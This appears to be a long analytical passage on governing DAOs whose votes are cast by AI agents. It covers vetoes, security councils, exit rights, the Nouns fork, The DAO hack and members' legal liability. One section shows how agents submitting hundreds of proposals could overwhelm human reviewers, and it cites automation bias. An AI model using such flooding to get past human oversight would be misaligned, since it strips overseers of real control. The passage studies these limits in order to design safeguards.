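Taking away the gain is probably more reliable than threatening the agent. Returning the outsider's catch to the lake worked better than expelling the outsider, and it doesn't require the outsider to fear anything or have a reputation to lose. A DAO can't recall a payment after sending it, but a contract could hold each grant for 30 days and let members vote to return it to the treasury. An agent would gain nothing from a returned grant, even if it had a new name. However, honest recipients would have to wait for their money, and a hostile majority could use the same vote to take back payments those recipients had earned.

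## Vetoes, human override and the right to leave

A hostile majority can win any vote, so many DAOs let someone outside the majority cancel what it decides. A person with a veto can stop a disastrous payment that every agent supported, but the agents then decide only what that person lets pass. Attackers can also bribe or threaten the veto holder, or steal that person's key, instead of misleading hundreds of agents.

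1F916's landlord and AgentCity's human panel both hold powers of this kind. The table shows the main forms such a power can take.

| Holder | Who triggers it | Time to act | If the holder is absent | If mistaken | If bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | The founder alone | Until the timelock ends | The harmful proposal takes effect | A good proposal fails | The buyer can block everything |
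| Elected council | A set number of members | The same, but the members must also agree | The same | Voters can elect others later | The buyer needs several members |
| Guardian who can only delay | The guardian | Until the timelock ends | The same | A good proposal takes effect late | The buyer can stall proposals |
| Court-like body | Anyone who challenges and pays a deposit | A fixed period to challenge, then longer to rule | With no challenger, the proposal takes effect | The loser can appeal | The bribes must survive every appeal |

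### Founders and councils

The Nouns Foundation held a founder's veto over Nouns DAO. *Nouns' next governance iteration*, by the DAO's developers (verbs, 2022), called it the last line of defence against a proposal to drain the treasury. Nouns Builder, software for starting similar DAOs, makes the veto optional but recommends it at first, because a new DAO has few votes. The founders can give up the veto whenever they choose. Nouns members hadn't elected the foundation's first board, and one member asked on the Nouns DAO forum whether the board would be able to wind down the veto.

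A veto can't move money, so a bribed founder can't use it to steal the treasury directly. The founder could still block every proposal, including one to abolish the veto, and ask to be paid to stop.

In ENS DAO, eight people share the veto. alextnetto.eth proposed the council in *Security Council* because the treasury was growing while the share of tokens that members had activated for voting was falling. At one point in December 2023, a raid on the treasury could have returned up to three times its cost. The council can cancel a proposal during the two-day timelock, but its contract allows it to do nothing else. Someone who controlled the whole council could cancel even a proposal to remove it, so the design lets anyone end the council's power after two years.

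The original plan required four of the eight members to sign a veto. An attacker would have to control four members to block honest proposals, or keep five from signing to get a theft past the council. *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* (katherine.eth, 2026) proposes a successor that needs five signatures, so blocking honest proposals would take control of five members, but getting a theft through would mean keeping only four from signing. The proposal would also have the new members sign an agreement with the ENS Foundation and provide a way to remove anyone who exceeded the mandate.

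A veto can also fail because nobody has tried it. In May 2025, janabe.eth drafted a RARI DAO proposal on Tally solely for the security council to veto.

Arbitrum's Security Council can move users' funds as well as cancel proposals. Late on April 20, 2026, New York time, it froze 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, that an attacker had taken from the finance project KelpDAO. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly replaced one of the network's core contracts with a version that could impersonate any sender. It used that version to send the ETH from the attacker's address to one that only Arbitrum's voters could unlock, then restored the original contract.

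Most of the forum members who replied approved, but several asked for published rules on when the council may do this. Nine of the council's 12 members are enough to do it, and the same method would work on anyone's ETH.

Freezing the money was much quicker than releasing it. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that an initial vote to release the money passed with 90.96% support. The proposal then needed a three-day delay and a second vote of 14 to 16 days, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*. In *Approve Release of Frozen ETH*, Gerstein served the DAO with a restraining notice on behalf of other claimants to the money, who had won court judgments against North Korea.

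### Guardians who delay and courts that review

A guardian who can only delay a proposal does less harm when mistaken or bribed than one who can veto it, provided the guardian can't delay the same proposal repeatedly. In Britain, the Parliament Act of 1911 replaced the House of Lords' veto over most bills with a delay of about two years, and a second act in 1949 cut the delay to one year.

A hostile majority still has its votes when the delay ends, so the delay helps only if people can act during it. In 2025, Lido introduced a system that combines delay with exit. Depositors, who don't vote on proposals, can lock up their deposit tokens in protest. Once they lock 1% of the total, passed proposals wait at least five extra days, and the delay grows as more depositors join. At 10%, no proposal can take effect until the protesters have had a chance to withdraw their money. Delaying an urgent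 fix for a bug that someone is exploiting can still amount to a veto.

A court-like body acts only when someone brings it a case. warden, in *V3 Proposal*, suggested that Nouns replace its veto with Kleros, a service that draws jurors at random from people who have put down its tokens as a deposit. It would work like this:

1. Someone submits a proposal with a deposit, and others have perhaps five days to challenge it.
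2. If nobody does, it takes effect. A challenger also puts down a deposit, and three jurors hear the case.
3. The losing side can pay to appeal to a larger jury, for example of seven, then 15, then 31.
4. Jurors who disagree with the final ruling lose their deposits, and the losing party's deposit goes to the winner.

Bribing two of the first three jurors is useless if a later jury reverses the ruling, so jurors who expect an appeal have a reason to refuse the bribe.

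In warden's version, the court checks a proposal against the DAO's constitution. Another Kleros developer said in the same discussion that no constitution was needed, because the jurors would decide only whether the transaction matched what members had voted for. That kind of court wouldn't stop a raid, because if a buyer with 101 seats wins a vote to take the treasury, the transaction matches the vote.

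### Tribunes and judges

Roman tribunes had one of the strongest vetoes on record. According to tradition, the common people created the office in 494 BC, and the number of tribunes later rose to ten. Any tribune could forbid an official's act by objecting in person, and could also block the other nine. A tribune wasn't supposed to spend a night outside the city and had to keep his door open to anyone who needed help. alextnetto.eth has a similar worry about availability, that council members may be unable to reach their wallets in an emergency.

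Opponents of a reform in Rome needed to win over only one tribune, because any tribune could veto it. In 133 BC, Marcus Octavius vetoed Tiberius Gracchus's plan to redistribute land, and Gracchus had the assembly remove him from office. In 23 BC, Augustus received the tribunes' powers for life without holding the office. Peaster suggests a "Tribune of the Plebs" for a new version of Nouns, after a few holders captured the first version. A single tribune would be an obvious target for the next group of buyers.

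Constitutional courts are more limited, because they can rule only on cases brought to them and must justify their rulings from a text. They also need protection from the majorities they restrain. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve one 12-year term and can't be reappointed, so a government can't reward them with another term. In Poland in 2015, a new governing majority filled three Constitutional Tribunal seats to which the previous parliament had already lawfully elected judges. The tribunal soon did little to restrain the government. A DAO runs the same risk if the same majority chooses its council and passes its proposals.

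### Twenty-two minutes per proposal

In Anons DAO, the 48-hour vote and 24-hour timelock would give a human reviewer 72 hours to examine a proposal. If the agents submitted 200 proposals in that time, a reviewer working around the clock would have about 22 minutes for each, and one working eight hours a day would have about seven.

A council of eight could divide the work so that each member reads 25 proposals and has almost three hours for each, again assuming no sleep. But if cancelling a proposal requires five signatures, four other members must either trust the one who read it or stop to read it themselves.

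Experiments suggest that people are poor at finding rare problems even when they have enough time. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Malicious proposals are about as rare, since Cai and colleagues found 69 among more than 10,000. Reading code is a different task from searching pictures, but people reviewing proposals also see a long run of harmless cases.

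Software could pick out the suspicious proposals. If it flagged ten of the 200, the sleepless reviewer would have more than seven hours for each. But people may then stop checking the rest. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this on a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). When an automated aid failed to report an event, people missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people who watched the instruments without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, about 65% followed it even though the instruments contradicted it.

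Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, object to adding ever more algorithms to supervise other algorithms. They want people to lead the audits, though they point out that machines decide far faster than people can oversee. People can lead the review in a DAO only if the DAO limits the number of proposals. If a careful review takes an hour and the reviewer works eight hours a day, the limit is eight proposals a day.

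The DAO could also require the reviewer's approval, so that unread proposals wait instead of taking effect. An attacker who submits 200 proposals would then cause a backlog rather than a theft. But if the reviewer fell ill, all spending would stop.

### The DAO: people overrule the code

People can overrule a smart contract even if its charter doesn't give them that power. The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that lost 3.6 million ETH in 2016. Its members voted on which projects to finance, and it had raised nearly $150 million, according to The Economist's *What are DAOs, or decentralised autonomous organisations?*.

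Investors who wanted to leave The DAO had to split off into a "child DAO", keep their money there for 27 days, and then take another 34 days to turn it back into ether, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). Three weeks before the attack, researchers had asked for a moratorium on the fund. One of them recalls in Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) that he feared the difficulty of leaving would distort how people voted.

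The flaw was in The DAO's split function, which paid out before it updated the balance. Suppose an attacker had a stake of 100 ETH. The DAO's contract checked the balance and sent 100 ETH to the attacker's contract, which immediately called the split function again. The balance still showed 100 ETH, so The DAO paid again. Thirty rounds would have produced 3,000 ETH from a stake of 100. Buterin (2016) described the attack in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* on June 17, while it was still going on.

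The stolen ether was then worth around $70 million. Fortune (2016) reported that a letter claiming to be from the attacker argued that the code allowed the withdrawals and the ether was therefore rightfully theirs. A volunteer group called Robin Hood also used hacking to move other ether out of the attacker's reach. The waiting periods also applied to the attacker, which gave everyone else several weeks to respond.

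On July 15, Wilcke wrote in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make this decision, and asked the community what it wanted. Five days later, a new version of Ethereum's software moved about 12 million ETH from the attacker's and the volunteers' contracts into one that repaid investors. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that about 85% of the miners, whose computers ran the network, adopted the new version.

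The transfers were valid under the contract's code, but the people running the network cancelled them. People can therefore override a DAO of agents even when its charter provides for no veto. Anons DAO, for example, runs on Base, a network that Coinbase launched, and people can change that network's software.

### Leaving with a share

Members who can't stop a decision may be able to leave with their share of the treasury before the decision takes effect. MolochDAO introduced this mechanism, called a rage quit, in 2019. Dialectic Group recommended it as the best protection for Nouns against an attacker with a majority.

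Suppose the 600-seat DAO from the earlier examples has a treasury of 600 ETH, and an attacker with 101 seats wins a vote to take everything. If the holders of the other 499 seats leave first with 1 ETH per seat, the attacker gets only 101 ETH, which is a profit only if the attacker's seats cost less than 1 ETH each. But members who don't vote probably won't notice that they should leave. If only the 100 seats that voted against the proposal leave, the attacker still gets 500 ETH. Agents that check every proposal would make exit a much better defence.

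Exit needs no judge, and nobody can bribe a veto holder who doesn't exist. This attracted Elad Mallel and David Brailovsky, two Nouns developers who presented the idea in December 2022 as an alternative to the foundation's veto. The DAO adopted a version of it in August 2023, described by Nelson (2023), in *A $27M Crypto Loss Reveals a Toxic Mix of Money-Hungry Traders*:

1. Any holder can call for a split, known as a fork.
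2. If holders of 20% of the Nouns outside the treasury join, the DAO stops spending for seven days while the others decide whether to leave too.
3. Those who leave receive a new DAO with their share of the assets.
4. Members of the new DAO can cash out whenever they like.

### The Nouns split of 2023

The first fork came within weeks, although nobody was attacking the DAO. Some members had long complained about its spending, such as $90,000 to name a species of frog, and many of those who left cited proposals to buy a digital artwork for millions of dollars. In September, holders of 472 Nouns left with about 16,750 ETH, worth over $27 million. This was about 55% of the 30,620 ETH in the treasury a week earlier, as reported in CoinDesk's *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for ‘Rage Quit’* (2023).

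Few of the holders who left wanted to start a thriftier Nouns. The new treasury fell to 7,700 ETH in three days as holders cashed out at 35.5 ETH per Noun, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days*. Some had paid 27 ETH or less, so they made at least 31%. One trader who bought 44 Nouns told Nelson that they began buying in August, when it was clear that the DAO would have to allow a fork. Fernau reports in *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To 'Rage Quit' Through New Fork* that just five people cashed out 152 Nouns.

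The fork protected dissenters by letting them recover their share before others could spend it. But it was meant for minorities, and the people who used it held more than half the Nouns that could leave, though they were only about a third of the holders. A group with 19% of the Nouns would have been unable to leave.

Spearbit, a security firm that audited the fork code, had listed profiting from a fork in a falling market as a low risk. By November, traders hoping for another fork were winning more than 90% of the auctions, according to *The Nouns Arb Game* (verbs, 2023).

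Changing the 20% threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. With 370 Nouns outside the treasury, a 10% threshold requires 37 Nouns and a 30% threshold requires 111, so a buyer who wins one auction a day needs 74 more days to reach the higher threshold. The DAO may spend more of its money during that time, so traders bid less. But they also accumulate more votes, which they use to oppose spending. With a very low threshold, traders would compete until prices were close to book value, and the DAO might be frozen much of the time.

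The developers preferred to raise the threshold and spend the treasury faster, so that a raider could take less. An earlier proposal, to destroy part of the treasury whenever the DAO spent too little, had already led to a second fork. Blockworks reported that at least 62 Nouns joined it, with about 2,035 ETH.

Company law has the same difficulty. In Delaware, shareholders who object to certain mergers can ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares and make the company pay it. Hedge funds began buying shares after a merger was announced to bring such claims, partly because the awards carried generous interest. In 2016, Delaware let companies pay early to stop the interest from accumulating, which made the trade less attractive but kept the shareholders' right to go to court.

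### Exit and voice

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how members of an organisation that gets worse can either leave or stay and try to change it. Leaving can warn the managers, but it can also remove the people who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's railways, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about service switched to trucks, so the railways lost those most likely to force them to improve.

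Nouns fits this account in part. One of the leavers claimed that more than 70% of the active Nouns that had contributed to the treasury were leaving. Afterwards, the people who wanted to spend less had fewer votes in the original DAO. But many of the leavers were traders who had never meant to stay, and their departure cost the DAO money but did not deprive it of critics.

Hirschman argues that loyalty keeps people from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work. An AI agent has no such loyalty unless its operator's instructions create it. Hundreds of agents built on the same model could also react to the same false alarm and leave within minutes. A seven-day period like the one in Nouns would give them time to check the alarm, if they could reverse their decision to leave before the period ended.

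### When to remove the veto

Supporters of removing a veto can point out that its holder could still be bought or mistaken even if the agents improve. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the agents will approve a disastrous payment of 1,000 ETH, and the holder would catch it 60% of the time. The veto saves 30 ETH a year on average. If there is also a 2% chance each year that someone captures the holder and does 200 ETH of damage, the veto costs 4 ETH a year on average and is clearly worth keeping. If better agents reduce the 5% to 0.5%, the veto saves only 3 ETH a year, which is less than it costs.

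It is hard to know whether the risk has really fallen to 0.5%. If 300 proposals in a row needed no veto, the true rate of bad decisions could still be about 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of cases). At 200 proposals every three days, a 1% rate would mean about two bad decisions every three days. The agents' record also applies only to the model they were running, which an operator can replace overnight.

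A clean record may also be partly due to the veto. Raiders have less reason to buy seats when someone can cancel their proposal, so the agents may never have faced a serious attack. If so, removing the veto would attract the first one.

ENS DAO's experience suggests that a fixed end date for a veto is hard to keep. The council's two-year term was supposed to give members time to activate more votes, but as it ran out, katherine.eth proposed a successor council with the same power, whose term would overlap with the first to avoid a gap. The proposal may have been prudent, but it also shows how a temporary veto can become permanent.

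Reducing the veto in stages would be safer. Agents with a good record could first make payments of up to, say, 0.1% of the treasury without review, subject to a monthly total. The limit could rise if they also resisted test attacks. Later, once members had a reliable way to leave, the veto over large transfers could become a power to delay them. The veto over changes to these limits should be removed last, because a majority that controlled the limits could remove all the other protections in a single vote.

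## Who is legally responsible for a decision by AI agents

Once nobody can veto the agents, they control the treasury completely, but they still have no legal standing. Someone harmed by their decision will look for a person or a company to sue. If the organisation has no legal form of its own, the person sued could be anyone who holds a seat.

### What a legal form adds

Suppose the members of a DAO vote to rent a server room for a year at $5,000 a month. A smart contract can pay the rent on time, but it can't sign the lease or sue the landlord over a leaking roof. The landlord wants a tenant that a court can order to pay, in case the members stop paying after three months, with $45,000 still owed.

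A registered company can sign contracts, own property and sue in its own name. It also gives its members limited liability, so they can lose what they put in but don't have to pay the company's debts with their own money. If the company owes its landlord $45,000 and has only $10,000 left, the landlord normally loses the other $35,000. Without limited liability, the landlord could pursue the members for it.

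An AI agent can help make a contract without being a party to it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract for the people who use it even if none of them has seen the terms. Courts also tend to hold whoever deploys a program responsible for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

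### Three lawsuits

bZx ran software for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed money. In August 2021, the company behind it handed control to a DAO and dissolved. One founder had explained that regulators could then ask for compliance in vain, because "we've given it all to the community". About three months later, a hacker emailed a bZx developer a document with hidden malware, stole the developer's private key and took about $55 million from users. The DAO's own compensation plan would allegedly have needed thousands of years to repay them.

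Nineteen users sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. Under California law, people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they don't intend to. The token holders could propose and vote on decisions, including whether to pay themselves from the treasury. The judge found it plausible that every token holder was a general partner. General partners are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can collect the whole debt from any one of them.

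The defendants objected that token holders had only narrow voting rights, and that making all of them liable without limit would radically expand partnership law. The judge answered that a partner needn't control the whole business, and that the founders had chosen not to register a company with limited liability. He also refused to apply the website's terms of use. The link to them was in small print, below at least 18 other links.

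Frankel (2023) concluded in *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* that anyone eligible to vote at the time of the hack faces liability. That is a fair reading of the judge's reasoning, but the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to assume that the users' factual allegations were true. He let the claims against one founder and two investment firms proceed and dismissed those against the other founder and two companies, though the users could file them again.

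The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, also sued the same DAO, renamed Ooki, accusing it of running an illegal trading platform and failing to check customers' identities. The DAO had no office to deliver papers to, so the CFTC asked to serve it through a help chat box and a forum on its website, according to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*.

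In June 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that could break commodities law. The DAO never appeared in court, so the CFTC won by default judgment. The court ordered the DAO to pay a penalty of $643,542 and stop trading permanently, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Claims Precedent Setting Legal Victory in Ooki DAO Litigation*.

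The judgment didn't make any individual member pay, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. The judgment carries less legal weight than a contested ruling because the court took the CFTC's factual allegations as true. Four outside groups did argue against the CFTC's legal position.

The CFTC argued that anyone who votes with Ooki tokens joins the association, and the court agreed that the CFTC could sue the DAO on that basis, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* says that the court may not have meant to make voting the only test of membership or to decide which members are liable.

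The third case concerns Lido, which pools users' ether, puts it up as collateral to help run Ethereum, and keeps part of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in the spring of 2023, sold them at a loss and sued, claiming that Lido should have registered them as securities. Lido DAO received notice of the case through a post on its forum, *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint in Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Its token holders voted to appoint an entity to respond, according to Lido DAO's page on Goverland.

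In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a company called Dolphin CL argued that Lido DAO was only software, so nobody could sue it. The judge rejected this argument in November 2024 because the DAO allegedly made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. He found that Samuels had adequately alleged that the DAO was a general partnership.

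This partnership was narrower than the one in *Sarcuni*. Samuels argued that it included only those who could "meaningfully participate" in running the business. Three investment firms stayed in the case because they had allegedly taken part in governance or planned to. The judge dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels alleged little more than that it had bought tokens and praised the project.

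The judge added that evidence might later show a partnership of only the founders, or of every token holder. A lawyer quoted by DL News said the order only lets the case proceed and sets no precedent. In September 2025, the court ruled that the defendants had waited too long to move the dispute to private arbitration (Donoho, 2025, *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*).

### Operators as partners

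These cases involved human voters, but the reasoning also applies to operators. Suppose the 600-seat DAO runs a lending service for profit. One operator has a single seat and its agent never votes, another has a single seat and its agent always votes, and a third runs 150 voting agents. The table shows each operator's probable legal position.

| Test | Silent seat | One voting seat | 150 voting seats |
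|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a token (*Sarcuni*) | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| Voting (the CFTC's argument in *Ooki*) | Not a member | Member | Member |
| Able to take part meaningfully (*Samuels*) | Not a partner | Probably not a partner | Partner |

A member of an association isn't automatically liable as a partner would be, so the test in the middle row poses less risk than the other two. But an operator that wants to be safe under all three tests can't hold a seat.

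Arguing that the agent chose how to vote looks like a weak defence for the operator, who decided to join, chose the model, wrote the instructions and would receive any payout. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

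Dolphin's argument would sound more convincing in a DAO like Anons, where the voters really are software. But the *Samuels* judge also relied on the allegation that people had created the DAO and deployed its code. People will have done the same for most DAOs whose voters are agents.

Partnership law works poorly when one party owns the tokens and another decides the vote, as with Event Horizon's delegates. Under *Sarcuni*, the token owner is a partner. The company whose software cast the vote might not be, because partners must co-own the business. The company's users could perhaps sue it afterwards, but they would be the first to face the claim.

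An operator may avoid liability for decisions the DAO made before the operator joined. A DAO that only gives grants to artists may fall outside partnership law, because a partnership must be a business run for profit.

Claimants can also seek a project's assets. In April 2026, an investor sued AI16Z DAO, along with the founder of the AI agent framework ElizaOS and his company, in a proposed class action over their token, according to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. In August, the founder said the project had used its remaining treasury and available funds to settle and that its foundation was closing, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The settlement doesn't show that the allegations were true.

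### Wyoming's two legal forms

Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming had passed laws limiting liability for DAOs by 2023, according to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*. Wyoming's 2021 act lets a DAO register as a limited liability company (LLC). At first, founders could choose to have the DAO managed by its members or by a smart contract, which the act called algorithmic management. A 2022 amendment required the members to manage the DAO, either alone or together with smart contracts. The law also requires that someone be able to update the contracts.

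The act therefore lets code carry out decisions but keeps members in the company. Unless the DAO's own rules say otherwise, it also releases members from most duties to each other, so a member who votes carelessly may owe the others nothing.

In 2024, Wyoming added a legal form called the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). A DUNA needs at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. It can run a business and pay members reasonable amounts for their work, but it can't distribute profits to them. Members don't owe the association's debts merely because they are members. Forming a DUNA should prevent a result like *Sarcuni*, since California's partnership law excludes associations formed under comparable statutes elsewhere.

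A DAO of agents could appear to meet the 100-member minimum for a DUNA without legally meeting it. If ten operators run ten agents each, the ledger shows 100 members. But an agent isn't a legal person, so a court would probably count only the ten operators and might decide that the DAO had never become a DUNA. All ten could then face claims as partners.

Nouns DAO became a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) under Wyoming law in 2024, partly to limit its members' liability and make it easier to deal with suppliers. A DUNA exists without registering, which suits anonymous members, but Mercury Bank had refused to open an account because it couldn't verify the DAO's status. Nouns DAO's *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association* (2025) asks the state legislature to allow optional registration. This would also help members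 who are sued, because otherwise a claimant can dispute whether the DUNA exists and keep them in court until they prove it.

The letter also asked the state to permit AI agents "in administration and governance", provided that human members could override them or revoke their powers. Nouns already had an experimental agent, GoverNoun, that worked with its voting system. The proposed rule would let an agent run most of a DUNA's business, but an organisation whose agents human members couldn't control wouldn't qualify.

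The proposal doesn't explain how to check that members are human, and most Nouns holders appear on the ledger only as wallet addresses. A right to override does little to protect the minority if a faction has enough votes to exercise it alone, as happened at Nouns in 2026.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that software could already control an American company without any new law:

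1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement, which is the company's internal contract, requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person leaves, and nobody takes their place.

The program would still not be a legal person, but the company is one. The company could therefore own a building or sign a lease, and the program would decide when to do so.

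The model LLC act, which many states have followed, dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern points out that the operating agreement could remove this rule, because it isn't on the act's list of rules that founders can't change. Alternatively, two companies could avoid dissolution by each becoming the only member of the other.

Lynn LoPucki agrees in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the method could work, but considers it dangerous. A court can't imprison such a company, and criminals could use it to hold money without appearing as owners. States compete for registration fees, so he doubts they would all change their laws to prevent this. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer disputes Bayern's reading of the law. He thinks LLC statutes are written for companies that have members, and that courts wouldn't let an agreement override this.

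Scherer's doubt matters even if Bayern has the better reading of the text. If a judge declared the company dissolved, its creator could lose limited liability for its debts. It would be safer for one person to remain the LLC's sole member, under an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the votes of 600 agents. The agents would make the same decisions, and the company would clearly have a member. But that person could probably change the agreement, so the agents' authority would depend on a promise not to change it.

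### AI on boards and in government

Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being. British law requires at least one human director. A board can ask an AI system for advice and follow it every time, but the human directors are still responsible for the decision. An LLC doesn't need a board, which is partly why Bayern's argument uses an LLC.

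Companies have announced AI board members. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, said it had given an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments. The law didn't recognise VITAL as a director, but the human directors agreed not to invest unless the algorithm approved. This gave it a veto that they could withdraw at any time.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. The appointment is striking because the fund owns much of the country's energy and transport industry. But SKAI has only one vote among several, so it can't approve anything alone, and calling it a board member doesn't make it liable as a director. If the board approved a ruinous deal by a margin of one vote, SKAI would have no money to compensate anyone.

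In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant on the government's website, as the minister for public procurement. The president's decree, however, made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running Diella.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies from granting or recognising it. All three laws also cover animals and natural features such as rivers.

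Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would place responsibility for harm mainly on an AI system's owner or user. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study the opposite approach, a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, partly because they feared that manufacturers would use it to escape liability, and the Commission didn't adopt it.

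Denying personhood to agents doesn't remove a DAO's power to spend, because a smart contract doesn't check whether a voter is a person. It may not stop Bayern's method either, since that method uses the company as the legal person. A ban on AI managers comes closer to stopping it, but a human manager who has promised to obey a program might still satisfy the ban. Rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes, such as California's limit on defences, seem more useful.

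### Can operators take the place of directors?

Shareholders are rarely liable for a company's decisions, so the law requires its directors to inform themselves before they decide and forbids them to use their position for their own benefit. Courts seldom hold directors liable for an honest, informed decision that turns out badly. But in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, though none of them had read the agreement.

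Directors are less likely to have to pay personally than this case suggests. A year later, Delaware let companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Directors also worry about their reputations and about testifying under oath. An AI agent doesn't have these worries, though its operator may.

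If one company runs an agent that makes a bad payment, holding the company liable is a reasonable substitute for a director's duty. AgentCity applies this principle by making owners pay for their agents' violations. This principle is much harder to apply when agents with many different owners decide together.

Suppose 100 operators have one agent each, and the agents vote 60 to 40 for an action that costs outsiders $1 million. Any one of the 60 operators can truthfully say that the vote would have passed without its agent. All 60 may also have used the same well-tested model, which made the same mistake 60 times, so a court might find that none of them was careless. Partnership liability avoids both difficulties because it doesn't depend on whose vote decided the result or whether each operator was careless. But it also makes the 40 operators whose agents voted against the action liable for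 it. In Delaware, by contrast, a director who has their dissent recorded when the board approves an unlawful dividend can avoid liability. A ledger would record an agent's dissent automatically.

Joint liability also shifts the cost to whoever can be found. If the 60 share the damages equally, each pays about $16,700, but if 45 are anonymous, the other 15 pay about $66,700 each. When the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878, its shareholders had unlimited liability. As the poorer ones went bankrupt, the liquidators demanded more from the rest, up to £2,750 for every £100 of stock. Only 254 of the 1,819 shareholders reportedly remained solvent.

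A large group also weakens each operator's reason to be careful. Suppose better testing costs $500 and reduces the expected damages by $6,000. One of ten directors who share the damages equally would save $600, which is more than the testing costs, but an operator with one of 600 seats would save only $10.

A fixed liability for each seat would at least make the risk predictable. From the Civil War until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed national bank in the United States could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. If operators in the 600-seat DAO each deposited $1,000 per seat, the DAO would have $600,000 for victims, even if every operator disappeared. An operator with 150 seats would have $150,000 at risk, but one with a single seat would still have little reason to prevent harm.

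A DAO could restore something like a director's duty by naming one person who is legally responsible for each large payment. That person would need time to examine the payment and the power to stop it, because few people would risk their savings on a vote they couldn't block. The agents' large payments would then be subject to a human veto again.
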